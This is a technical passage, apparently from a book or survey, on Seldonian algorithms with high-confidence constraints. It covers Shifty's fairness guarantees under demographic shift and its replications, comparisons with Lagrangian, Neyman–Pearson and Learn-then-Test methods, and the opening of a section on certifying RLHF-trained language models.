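*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduces Shifty, a class of Seldonian algorithms designed for this problem. The user names a demographic attribute, such as race or age group, whose proportions may change. Shifty assumes that within each group, people's features, outcomes and other attributes keep the same joint distribution. It needs only the new proportions, not records from the new population.

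The safety test weights each record by its group's new share of the population divided by its old share. These are importance weights, as in off-policy evaluation, with groups in place of actions.

| | Group A | Group B | Overall false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share of non-reoffenders | 80% | 20% | 14% |
| New share of non-reoffenders | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Weight | 0.625 | 2.5 | |

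The weighted average over the old data is 0.8 × 0.625 × 10% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 30% = 20%, which is the rate in the new city. The calculation works because the 10% and 30% rates are the same in both places, as the assumption requires.

A user is more likely to know each group's share of the new population than its share of the non-reoffenders, so Shifty calculates the second from the first with Bayes' theorem. Suppose the groups will be equally common in the new city, and that 75% of group A and 50% of group B do not reoffend. Group A then makes up 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.50) = 60% of the non-reoffenders, and the overall false positive rate is 18%. Shifty estimates the 75% and the 50% from the training data but treats them as exact, so the test ignores the sampling error in these estimates.

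The test then applies an ordinary confidence bound to the weighted records. Giguere and colleagues used Student's t, which makes their version quasi-Seldonian, but any bound discussed earlier would work if it allows for the wider range of the weighted values. With 4,000 non-reoffenders and the rates in the table, the 95% upper bound is 14.9% without weights, so the tool passes, but 21.6% with them, so the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" (NSF).

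Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise, because the 800 people from group B have to represent half of the new population. In this example, the user would need about 2.3 times as many records to match the precision of sampling the new city directly.

### When the user knows only a range

Few users can predict the new proportions exactly, so Shifty also accepts a range for each group's share and uses the largest upper bound among the mixes within those ranges. If group B could make up anywhere from 20% to 40% of non-reoffenders, the worst case is 40%, which gives a false positive rate of 18%.

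Shifty does not have to divide δ among the infinitely many mixes it covers, because one of them is the true mix, and the bound for that mix is valid with probability at least 1 − δ. The largest bound is at least as high as that one, so it is at least as likely to be valid. In practice, a numerical optimizer searches for the largest bound, and the guarantee depends on its finding it.

This approach can be too cautious when a constraint compares several rates. Shifty bounds each rate separately and then combines the bounds with interval arithmetic. It may pair the mix that is worst for women's rate with a different mix that is worst for men's, although only one mix can occur. Giguere and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the final interval wider but not invalid, and they suggest the problem for future work.

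### How Shifty performed

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on two data sets that appeared earlier. With the Adult census records, a classifier predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The constraints compared Black and white people, and the proportions of women and men shifted. With the Brazilian student records, the constraints compared women and men, and the racial proportions shifted. The table shows some of the shifts. Giguere and colleagues number the groups instead of naming them.

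| Group | Share in training | Share after the known shift | Range for the unknown shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, first sex | 32.4% | 15.0% | 16.2% to 66.1% |
| Adult, second sex | 67.6% | 85.0% | 33.8% to 83.8% |
| Students, largest racial group | 87.1% | 60.0% | 61.0% to 90.9% |
| Students, a small racial group | 0.6% | 30.0% | 0.4% to 30.4% |
| Students, smallest racial group | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% to 30.1% |

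The ranges for the students amount to assuming that 70% of the new population resembles the old one and that the other 30% could have any racial mix. For the Adult dataset, the paper gives the unrestricted part as 25%, but the ranges in its table correspond to 50%.

The researchers treated each data set as a complete population and drew training sets from it, so they could calculate exactly how each model would behave after the shift. For the unknown shift, they judged each model on whichever mix within the ranges gave it the worst result.

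*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* tests Shifty on the Adult dataset, with δ = 5% and 25 trials for each amount of data. After the shift, Shifty's failure rate stayed below 5%, while ordinary Seldonian algorithms often violated constraints they had met on the original population. This contrast is the clearest evidence that the problem is real and that reweighting solves it. Shifty was as accurate as the ordinary algorithms and needed slightly more data to avoid returning NSF. However, 25 trials are too few to confirm a failure rate below 5%, since even zero failures would be compatible with a true rate of 11%.

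The comparison with other methods is less informative. Under the disparate impact constraint, Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and RFLearn (which is designed for changes in people's features) failed in every trial before and after the shift, so the shift can't explain those failures. Some failures were also small. Under demographic parity, where the limit was 5 percentage points, RFLearn's models exceeded the limit after the shift by an average of only 1.75 points.

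On the student data, Shifty again kept its failure rate within 5% under the known shift. It usually returned a model for disparate impact and demographic parity but tended to return NSF for the other three fairness definitions. Giguere and colleagues attribute this to strict limits, and every competing method exceeded the 5% failure rate on those three definitions. The claim in their introduction that NSF "rarely happens in practice" therefore holds for only some of their experiments.

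A wide range can require a lot of data, as the smallest racial group shows. A safety set of 5,000 students would include about ten from this group, and the test might have to count them as 30% of the population. Student's t is unreliable when so few people carry so much weight, and with a strictly valid bound the algorithm would probably return NSF.

### Replications and a 2026 comparison

Outside researchers have replicated these experiments, unlike the fairness studies described earlier. In *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023) reran the original code with small adjustments. They found that Shifty reliably kept its fairness guarantee, but they could not verify that it did so without losing accuracy. They also found that some settings in the code differed from those in the original paper. Because they reused the code, their results are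 better evidence that the experiments are repeatable than that the implementation is correct.

Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023) published a second replication, *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of “Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift”*, in the same journal. According to the summary that accompanies their code, Shifty never returned an unfair model, even with a new data set and a different type of classifier. Shifty was about 3% less accurate than the other fairness methods. They did not find enough evidence that Shifty stops returning NSF as the training data grow.

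The two teams seem to disagree about accuracy because they were checking different claims. In its introduction, the original paper promises "no loss of accuracy" with enough data, but in its results it reports "only a minor loss". A loss of 3% contradicts the first claim and supports the second.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, September 2026) reports much larger losses. It uses Shifty as a baseline for a new method, STABLE, which starts from the fact that a model's overall share of positive predictions changes in a straight line as one group becomes more common. If the model gives a positive prediction to 80% of one group and 40% of the other, the overall share falls from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from none of the population to all of it. The slope of the line is the 40-point gap between the groups. STABLE combines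 many models, each trained for a different mix of groups, so that the line is nearly flat and stays close to a target level.

In all of the experiments by Taturyan and colleagues, Shifty achieved small gaps between groups, but its accuracy was low. On COMPAS, the criminal records data, its accuracy stayed close to 50%. On Adult, it was up to 30 percentage points below that of an ordinary model. They also report a "deployment gap", the largest difference between the share of positive predictions and the target as the mix changes. Shifty's deployment gap was at least as large as the ordinary model's in every setting on these two data sets.

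The deployment gap is of little use for judging Shifty, because the target was set from the ordinary model's average prediction and Shifty was not required to stay near it. For example, a classifier that rejects everyone treats the groups identically under any population mix, but it is far from the target.

The loss of accuracy is more serious, and part of it comes from limits that were very strict for the amount of data. Some runs allowed a gap between groups of only 0.5 percentage points. With 1,500 people per group in the safety data and positive predictions for 40% of them, the t-test's margin is about 2 points for each group, so only a model that gives almost everyone the same prediction can pass. On COMPAS, where roughly half of the defendants reoffended, such a model is right about half the time.

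This does not explain the worst results on Adult. About three-quarters of the people in it earn less than $50,000, so a classifier that always predicts the lower income is right about 75% of the time and has no gap. Ordinary models reach about 85%, so a loss of 30 points puts Shifty about 20 points below this trivial classifier. The likely cause is candidate selection. Buchner and colleagues noted that Shifty's code uses a gradient-free search method, which needs more time and larger data sets, while the competing methods use different models and optimizers. A better search could improve accuracy without affecting the guarantee.

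Taturyan and colleagues discarded the runs in which Shifty returned NSF, up to five of the ten at some settings. This is reasonable for measuring the accuracy of returned models, but it hides how often a user would get no model. They also averaged the gaps over the remaining runs and did not count how many exceeded the limit, so their results neither confirm nor refute the guarantee.

The Shifty paper's most realistic experiment trained models on census survey data from California and evaluated them in 11 other states. The states differ in more than their racial proportions, so Shifty's assumption is unlikely to hold exactly. Shifty still had the smallest average gap between groups of any method, again with a large loss of accuracy. This is mildly encouraging, although a model that predicts nearly the same thing for everyone would also have a small gap in every state.

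### Bounds for wider changes

When people within a group change too, reweighting by group is not enough. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) bounds how unfair a model can become when the user knows only how far each group's distribution might move. The general bound applies regardless of what caused the change, how the user measures its size, or which statistical definition of group fairness is used. The paper also gives specific bounds for two common kinds of change, covariate shift and label shift. In covariate shift, people's features change but the relation between features and outcomes does not. In label shift, outcomes become more or less common, but people with a given outcome have the same features as before.

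Such a bound could extend a safety test. Suppose the user knows that no event's probability will change by more than 2 percentage points. A false alarm is an event, so the classifier's false-alarm rate can rise by at most 2 points. A hospital with a limit of 10% would have to certify a rate of at most 8% on its existing data. With 4,000 test records and the exact binomial bound, the classifier could produce at most about 290 false alarms and still pass, instead of 368. If the constraint limits the gap between two groups' rates, the allowances for both groups add up.

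The same kind of allowance is useless for rare harms. If the limit is a miss rate of 0.1%, allowing for a change of 0.1 percentage points uses up all of it. A bound on ratios works better. If no type of malignant tumor, however finely defined, becomes more than twice as common among malignant tumors, the miss rate can at most double. The hospital would then need to certify a rate of 0.05%, which takes about 6,000 malignant tumors without a miss instead of 3,000.

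In every case, the user has to supply the size of the change, which cannot be estimated from the original data. Records from the new population help even before their outcomes are known, because they show how the features have changed. Checking whether the relation between features and outcomes has changed requires outcomes from the new population, and a user who has enough of those can run the safety test on them directly.

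### Environments that keep changing

A patient's metabolism or a shopper's tastes may keep changing, so there is no single new population to plan for. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) extended Seldonian reinforcement learning to this case by treating a policy's past performance as a time series.

Suppose the current policy earns a steady 0.55 per month. Off-policy evaluation shows that a new policy would have earned 0.70, 0.66, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.54 over the past five months. Its average is 0.62, so a test that ignores time would approve it if there were enough data. But the trend points to 0.50 next month, which is worse than the current policy.

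The method of Chandak and colleagues has three steps:

1. Use importance weights to estimate what the new policy would have earned in each past history.
2. Fit a smooth curve to these estimates and extend it to the period when the policy will be in use.
3. Compute a confidence interval for the forecast, and adopt the new policy only if its lower bound is above the upper bound for a policy already known to be safe.

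The interval comes from the wild bootstrap, which repeatedly flips the signs of the curve's errors at random and refits the curve. This method allows the noise to vary over time, but the interval is only approximately valid for finite data, so the algorithm is quasi-Seldonian.

The central assumption is that each policy's performance follows a smooth curve of a known form, plus independent noise with mean zero. The user chooses the form, for example a combination of a few sine and cosine waves. A sudden change, such as a new medication that alters a patient's response to insulin, violates the assumption, and the earlier data may contain no sign that it is coming.

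Chandak and colleagues tested the method on simulations of a recommender system and diabetes treatment, varying how fast the environment changed. A Seldonian algorithm that assumed a constant environment exceeded its permitted failure rate when the changes were fast. The new method kept its failure rate close to the permitted level. The simulated environments were designed to change smoothly, so the experiments do not show how often real environments change that way.

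Forecasting also takes more data than averaging. For evenly spaced observations with equal noise, a straight-line forecast of the next value has about four times the variance of a simple average, and a quadratic forecast has about nine times. A user who allows for more complicated changes therefore needs much more data to approve the same policy, and importance weighting already requires large amounts over long sequences.

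A policy can also change the environment. For example, frequent recommendations of one kind may change what a shopper likes. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2022) estimate future performance in such cases by assuming that the way the environment changes stays fixed. A safety test would also need a valid bound on the error of that estimate.

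### Changes that nobody specified

All these methods require the user to describe the change in advance, by specifying the groups, a maximum distance or the form of a curve. Their guarantees don't cover changes outside that description. A user who tells Shifty that racial proportions may shift has no guarantee if a university starts to attract different students within each race, or if professors begin to grade more strictly. The prompts that people send to a language model can also change in unexpected ways.

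The guarantees are especially hard to maintain when people respond to the model. Once job applicants learn which words raise a résumé score, they will use those words, and the score will predict their aptitude less well. Earlier data sets don't contain this change because the model itself causes it, and a different model would have caused a different change. Chen and colleagues' bound covers such responses in principle, but the user must know beforehand how strongly people will respond.

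Corrupted training data can also defeat the guarantee. *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) showed that altering even a few records could make some of these algorithms approve an unsafe policy.

A user can still monitor the model after deployment with the betting method described earlier, with the gambler now betting that the rate of harm is above the limit. Reaching 20 dollars is then evidence that the rate has exceeded the limit at some point, even if it has varied. If a hospital's false-alarm rate rises to 14%, against a limit of 10%, a gambler who starts with one dollar at that moment and bets optimally for the new rate needs about 370 records on average to detect the violation. The patients in those records have already experienced the higher rate, and the hospital must learn the true diagnoses soon enough to act on them.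 A lender may wait years to find out who repays, and it never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

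## How does this differ from Lagrangian optimization and Neyman–Pearson classification?

Optimization and statistics have their own methods for training a model within a limit, which we can compare with the Seldonian design using a single task. A company wants an email filter that makes as few errors as possible while keeping its false positive rate (FPR), the share of legitimate emails it blocks, at or below 5%. So g(θ) = FPR(θ) − 0.05, and the company chooses δ = 5%.

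The numbers come from a simulation by Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, with emails added here as an illustration. Each email has a score, and the filter blocks every email that scores above a threshold. Legitimate emails have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and variance 1, spam has mean 2 and variance 1, and half of all emails are spam. Anyone who knows these distributions can calculate the best thresholds:

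| Filter | Threshold | Legitimate emails blocked | Spam caught | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors, no limit | 1.00 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| Fewest errors within the limit | 1.645 | 5.0% | 63.9% | 20.6% |

The company has only a sample of emails and must find something close to the second filter from that.

### Putting a price on violations

A Lagrangian method adds the constraint to the objective at a price λ, which is at least zero:

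L(θ, λ) = error(θ) + λ ( FPR(θ) − 0.05 ).

If the user fixes λ, this is the penalty method from the first section, also known as a soft constraint. Since half of the emails are legitimate, the penalty raises the loss for blocking one from 1 to 1 + 2λ, while the loss for missing a spam email stays at 1. With λ = 1 the best filter blocks 6.1% of legitimate emails, and with λ = 2 it blocks 3.6%. Blocking exactly 5% requires λ = 1.32, a value the user can't work out from the limit alone.

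Thomas and colleagues demonstrated this difficulty with the résumé line. They added the penalty λ|d(θ)| to the mean squared error and fitted lines to 1,000 training sets for each of many values of λ. The average gap between the groups fell to the limit of 0.1 at λ ≈ 4.9. A user with only one training set would not have enough data to find this value. Even at this λ, roughly half of the training sets would give a line with a gap above 0.1, because only the average meets the limit.

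The value 4.9 doesn't match the objective as printed. With unlimited data, that objective gives a slope of (2 + λ)/3 for λ up to 1, so the gap reaches 0.1 at λ = 0.85 and vanishes at λ = 1. Penalizing the squared gap would require λ ≈ 4.3, which is closer to 4.9, so the experiment probably used that penalty. This strengthens the argument, because the right λ then depends on details of the penalty as well as on the population. Thomas and colleagues argue that a tolerance ε is easier to choose, since it is in the same units as the prediction errors.

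### Letting the algorithm find the price

An algorithm can also search for λ itself, by treating the problem as a game between two players. One player chooses the model to make L small, and the other chooses λ to make it large:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of L(θ, λ).

If the filter blocks more than 5% of legitimate emails, the second player can make L as large as it likes by raising λ. If the filter blocks fewer, the second player's best choice is λ = 0. The first player therefore does best with the most accurate filter that meets the limit. In practice, the algorithm trains a model for the current λ and then updates

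λ ← max( 0, λ + η (FPR − 0.05) ),

where η is a step size. With η = 10 and a start at λ = 0, the first filter blocks 15.9% of legitimate emails, so λ rises to 1.09. The next filter blocks 5.7%, λ rises to 1.16, and the process approaches 1.32. The bandit method of Guo and colleagues, described earlier, adjusts its penalty in the same way.

The final λ measures how much loosening the limit would lower the overall error. Here, loosening it from 5% to 6% would lower the error by about 1.2 percentage points.

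However, the algorithm computes the FPR from its training data. A stricter filter catches less spam, so the algorithm chooses a filter right at the limit, which might block 25 of the 500 legitimate emails in the sample. The filter's true FPR is then about as likely to be above 5% as below it. Tong and colleagues generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 records each and chose the lowest threshold that met the limit on each set. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true FPR within the limit, and five-fold cross-validation did no better. The spam filter has only one adjustable number, and a model flexible enough to memorize its training data, like the classifier described earlier, can exceed the limit by far more.

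### The method behind Fairlearn

Fairlearn, which violated constraints in the Seldonian experiments discussed earlier, is based on this game. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) showed that for any λ the first player's problem is ordinary classification with different penalties for different mistakes, which existing software can solve. The paper's algorithm trains one classifier per round and returns a random mixture of them. If one filter blocks 4% of legitimate emails and another blocks 6%, choosing between them by coin toss for each email blocks 5% on average. Mixing allows better tradeoffs than any single classifier, but it may treat two identical emails differently. When there are few constraints, a user who wants a single classifier can try a grid of λ values instead.

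Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the mixture's true violation is at most the sum of two terms. The first comes from stopping the game early and capping λ, and more computation reduces it. The second is sampling error, which shrinks with more data but grows with the complexity of the set of classifiers. They also loosen the limit applied to the training data to keep sampling error from excluding the best acceptable classifier. A safety test instead tightens the limit, to keep sampling error from letting an unacceptable classifier pass.

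Their method covers many fairness definitions, but the group over which a rate is computed cannot depend on the classifier's predictions. The company could therefore limit the share of legitimate emails that the filter blocks, but not the share of blocked emails that are legitimate. A Seldonian algorithm can enforce the second limit by expressing that share as a ratio of two rates.

### A second data set for the multiplier

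Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, moved part of the game to separate data. One player fits the model on a training set, and the other sets the multipliers according to violations on a validation set. Once the training set is fixed, the validation data can influence the model only through the multipliers, of which there is one per constraint, plus a weight on the objective. The validation data therefore choose from a small family of models, however complex each model is. For m constraints and n validation records, the gap between the validation rate and the true rate is at most of order

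√( ( m ln(1/ε) + ln(m/δ) ) / n ),

where ε is the precision of the optimization. The complexity of the model does not appear.

They compared this with a one-data-set version of the game that used the same records in total. The table shows the test error rate and the largest constraint violation, both averaged over 100 runs.

| Data | Error, one set | Error, two sets | Violation, one set | Violation, two sets |
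|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 17.3% | 19.9% | 2.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Business listings (Google) | 22.2% | 22.1% | 7.3 points | 7.2 points |
| Adult | 15.6% | 16.9% | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |
| COMPAS | 35.3% | 37.8% | 3.8 points | 0.4 points |

Using separate data reduced violations on three of the four data sets, with some loss of accuracy. The average violation was still above zero on two of those three. It was negative on the third, Communities and Crime, but an average does not show how many runs broke the limit. The experiments also used a simplified algorithm that the theorems do not cover. Cotter and colleagues say the method improves how well constraints carry over to new data, which their results support, but they do not present it as a certificate for any particular model.

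### Probably approximately correct constrained learning

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, asked when learning under constraints is possible at all. In their definition, a set of models is learnable if, for every ε and δ, enough data yield a model that with probability 1 − δ

1. performs within ε of the best model that meets the constraints, and
2. exceeds each limit on an average by at most ε.

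They proved that a set of models is learnable in this sense exactly when it is learnable without constraints. It is enough to find the model that performs best on the data while meeting the constraints on the data, given a number of records N of at least

N = C ( d + ln(1/δ) ) / ε²,

where C is a constant and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the set of models is.

The first condition is stronger than anything in the Seldonian definition, which doesn't require the returned model to perform well. The second allows the filter to block up to 5% + ε of legitimate emails, but the company could keep the true rate within 5% by training against a limit of 5% − ε. The important difference is how much data a useful ε requires. For a linear filter with 20 inputs, d is 21, and ε = 1 percentage point requires 240,000 × C records. For a neural network with a VC dimension in the millions,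 the formula gives tens of billions. If the observed rate is 4%, a safety test with the exact binomial bound can certify the 5% limit from about 1,350 legitimate emails, whatever the model. Networks usually generalize much better than VC bounds suggest, but a proof that relies on the bound still requires the larger amount of data.

Finding the best constrained model is also hard when the model is a neural network. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore solve the dual problem, which is the multiplier game with the order of the players reversed. Their proof assumes convex losses, a set of models rich enough to approximate any function of interest, and a training routine that comes close to the minimum for any λ. A false positive rate is not a convex loss because it counts errors, so the company would need a smooth substitute.

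The standard bound shows that the dual problem's value is close to the best achievable performance, but not that the resulting model nearly satisfies the constraints. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) points out this gap and bounds the violation under further conditions. *AL-CoLe* (2025) proves a similar result for the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty to the usual linear one. Its bound on the violation depends on the number of records and on δ. Both results establish only near-feasibility, so neither provides a test of the particular model that training produces.

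### Neyman–Pearson classification

Neyman–Pearson classification addresses the filter's exact problem. It adapts Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's approach to hypothesis testing, which limits one type of error and minimizes the other. The more serious mistake, labeling a class 0 case as class 1, is called a type I error, and the reverse is a type II error. For the company, class 0 is legitimate email. For a cancer clinic, it would be patients with cancer, so a type I error would be a missed diagnosis, which doctors would normally call a false negative.

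Early Neyman–Pearson theory resembles constrained learning. Scott and Nowak (2005), in *A Neyman-Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, minimized the type II error on the training data subject to a slightly relaxed limit on the type I error, and proved that the true type I error would exceed α by at most a small amount. Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, combined a finite collection of classifiers, using a convex substitute for the error count and a training limit stricter than α to keep the true type I error within α. In both papers, the allowance for chance grows with the number or complexity of the classifiers. According to Tong and colleagues, one later method based on VC theory needed more data than many applications have, and another based on concentration inequalities could be too conservative.

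Their own "umbrella algorithm" avoids these allowances. It works with any method that gives each case a score, such as logistic regression or a neural network:

1. Train the scoring function on all of the spam and half of the legitimate emails.
2. Score the n legitimate emails in the other half, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and block any email that scores above it.

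The remaining question is which k to use. Let q be the score that exactly 5% of legitimate emails exceed. The filter breaks the limit only if its threshold is below q, which means that at least k of the n held-out scores are below q. Each score is below q with probability 95%, independently of the others, so the probability of breaking the limit is

v(k) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ,

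where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n emails. This is exact when the scores are continuous and an upper bound otherwise. The algorithm uses the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ, because a lower threshold catches more spam.

The most cautious choice is k = n, the highest score in the held-out set. It breaks the limit only if all n scores are below q, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. The algorithm therefore needs

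n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α) = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4,

or 59 held-out legitimate emails. This is the same arithmetic as for a safety test that observes no violations.

The minimum number of held-out cases matters most when class 0 is rare. Tong and colleagues applied the method to 6,365 historical records, only 60 of which preceded a state-led mass killing. Holding out half of these 60 gives 30 cases, too few for α = δ = 5%. Even at δ = 10%, they could not certify a miss rate below 7.4%. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to data in multi-dimensional arrays and sets both α and δ to 10% by default, which requires only 22 held-out cases.

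### Why the umbrella algorithm does better on this task

With 500 held-out legitimate emails, the smallest valid k is 484, so the filter blocks the 16 highest-scoring ones. A Seldonian safety test with the exact binomial bound would also pass a filter only if it blocked at most 16 of the 500. The methods differ in when they fix the threshold. The safety test requires a finished filter, and one with a true rate just under 5% would block about 25 emails and fail. A filter needs a true rate of at most about 2.4% to have a 90% chance of passing. The umbrella algorithm sets the threshold after seeing the held-out scores, so its filter always blocks 16 of those emails and has a true rate that averages 3.4%.

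| Method, with 500 held-out legitimate emails | Typical true FPR | Spam caught |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible filter | 5.0% | 64% |
| Umbrella algorithm | 3.4% | 57% |
| Safety test, 90% chance of passing | 2.4% | 51% |

The umbrella algorithm can safely use the same emails to choose and to certify a threshold because raising the threshold can only lower the false positive rate. The procedure is equivalent to testing every threshold from the highest down and stopping at the first failure, which, as an earlier section explained, does not require dividing δ to correct for multiple comparisons. The algorithm therefore satisfies the definition of a Seldonian algorithm for this one constraint.

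The same feature limits the method, which needs an error rate that moves in one direction as a single threshold changes. The gap between two groups' false positive rates does not have this property, because it may widen or narrow as the threshold rises. The résumé line has no threshold. *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (2023) combines a limit on type I error with a fairness requirement by using separate thresholds for groups. Its theorem needs a slightly stricter target, α − η, to allow for sampling error, but the paper's implementation omits this allowance.

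Wrong labels can also make the algorithm too cautious. If some of the held-out "legitimate" emails are really spam, they tend to have high scores and push the threshold up. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects for this with a lower threshold. The corrected algorithm breaks the limit with probability at most δ plus terms that vanish as the data grow, so in Seldonian terms its guarantee is only approximate. Both versions assume that records within each class are independent and come from the population the classifier will be used on.

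### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, extended this kind of guarantee beyond error rates that only rise or only fall as a setting changes. The method takes a trained model with a few adjustable settings, such as a threshold. The user lists the settings to consider, and the method tests, for each one, the hypothesis that its risk exceeds the limit α. After correcting for multiple testing, it returns every setting for which it rejects the hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, *all* of the returned settings are within the limit.

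The user can therefore pick any setting from the returned list, including the one that performs best on the same data. An empty list corresponds to No Solution Found. The guarantee, Pr(risk ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data, has the same form as a behavioral constraint.

The correction for multiple testing determines how strict each test is. If the company tests 100 thresholds on its 500 legitimate emails and divides δ equally among them (the Bonferroni correction), each filter may block at most 10 emails. If it tests them from the highest threshold down and stops at the first failure, each may block up to 16, as in the umbrella algorithm. When the best order is unclear, the company can start from several points and give each a share of δ. A more general scheme redistributes the share of δ from each setting that passes to neighboring settings, which are likely to be acceptable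 too.

For losses between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues base their tests on an inequality that combines results by Hoeffding and Bentkus. Gaffke's test, described earlier, could now serve the same purpose.

The method also covers several risks at once. A setting is unacceptable if it breaks any limit, and it is approved only if it passes the test for every limit, each at the full δ. A setting that breaks a limit can be approved only if that limit's own test wrongly passes it, which happens with probability at most δ. The same reasoning improves on the 90% joint guarantee that the first section gave for two constraints at δ = 5% each. The standard Seldonian design returns its candidate only if it passes every test, so the probability of returning a model that breaks either limit is at most 5%.

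Learn then Test doesn't retrain the model, so it helps only if some setting of the existing model meets the limit. No threshold can fix a filter whose scores barely separate spam from legitimate email. Seldonian candidate selection searches over the model's parameters while accounting for the constraint. This gives it more ways to meet the limit, but the algorithm tests only one candidate.

### Comparing the methods

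The guarantees in the table hold with high probability over a random draw of the data in the third column.

| Method | Guarantee about the limit | Data that are random | Constraints | Can return no model | Main driver of data needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | None | None | Anything that fits in the objective | No | No guarantee to pay for |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Exceeds it by at most a margin | Training data | Rates over groups that don't depend on predictions | No | Complexity of the models |
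| Cotter and colleagues | Exceeds it by at most a margin | Validation data | Averages | No | Number of constraints |
| Chamon and Ribeiro | Exceeds it by at most ε | Training data | Averages, or limits on nearly every case | No | Complexity of the models |
| Umbrella algorithm | Meets it | Held-out class 0 cases | One error rate with a threshold | Yes, with too few cases | Number of class 0 cases |
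| Learn then Test | Every returned setting meets it | Calibration data | Anything with a valid test | Yes | Number and order of settings |
| Seldonian design | A returned model meets it | All the data | Anything with a valid confidence bound | Yes | The candidate's distance from the limit |

Chance-constrained programming, an older branch of optimization, has a form similar to the Seldonian formulation but treats the future environment, rather than the training data, as random. It requires Pr( g(θ, W) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ, where W is the environment that a fixed model θ will face. For example, a robot's controller might have to avoid harm in 95% of possible environments. Thomas and colleagues note that most versions require the user to know the distribution of W. A behavioral constraint does not require this knowledge.

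The umbrella algorithm is the best of these methods for a single false positive limit with enough class 0 cases. Learn then Test suits a trained model with a few settings to adjust. The Seldonian design is most useful when meeting the limit requires changing the model itself, as with the résumé line.

A user can also combine the methods, because the safety test's guarantee holds for any candidate that does not depend on the safety data. The multiplier game is a natural way to find such a candidate, as long as its target is set well inside the limit, at about 2.4% for the company's filter. Thomas and colleagues say that an algorithm that tuned λ automatically and guaranteed the result with a finite-sample bound would be an instance of their framework.

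Learn then Test offers one way to build such an algorithm. In the résumé example, the user could fit ten lines to the candidate data, one for each of ten values of λ, then test them on the safety data from the largest λ to the smallest, stopping at the first failure. The user would specify only the tolerated gap and δ, and the data would determine λ.

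## Can language models and other generative systems be certified this way?

The safety test works for candidates of any size, so a developer could apply it to a language model. Collecting test data is easier than it was for insulin doses, because the developer can run the candidate on held-out prompts before any user sees its responses. The test therefore doesn't need importance weights. Scoring the responses is hard because no formula measures how harmful a paragraph is and people can't read every response, so current methods train a second model to do it.

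### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing two responses to the same prompt. A reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score, usually by assuming that

Pr(people prefer y⁺ to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where x is the prompt, r is the score, and the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

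A single score mixes helpfulness with harm. A detailed answer to a request for help with a crime is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harm, and used them to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. Labelers also marked each response as safe or harmful, and these labels were used to train the cost model so that zero cost is the boundary between safe and harmful responses.

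Ideally, every response would have a harmfulness score of at most zero. Dai and colleagues found this hard to ensure with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead and trained the model with the multiplier game from the previous section. After three rounds, the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's responses that labelers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. But the method does not bound how often training produces a model whose average score exceeds the limit.

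### A safety test on the average cost

High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), the algorithm of Chittepu and colleagues, adds that guarantee. Its constraint function is

g(θ) = (average cost of model θ's responses) − τ,

where τ is the user's limit. During training, the algorithm enforces a deliberately pessimistic version:

average cost + K × (standard deviation of the costs) ≤ τ.

The factor K comes from the inflated margins described earlier. With δ = 0.1, 4,000 safety prompts and a training batch of 128 responses (32 on each of four processors), K is about 0.5. After training, the model answers the held-out prompts, and the safety test applies Student's t to the costs. The test's margin is only about 0.02 standard deviations, so a model that meets the training constraint is about 25 times as far inside the limit as the test requires.

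The published pseudocode compares the bound on the average cost with 0 instead of τ, which is correct only when τ = 0. With τ = −12, it would approve a model whose average cost was −1, so an implementation has to subtract τ from each cost first.

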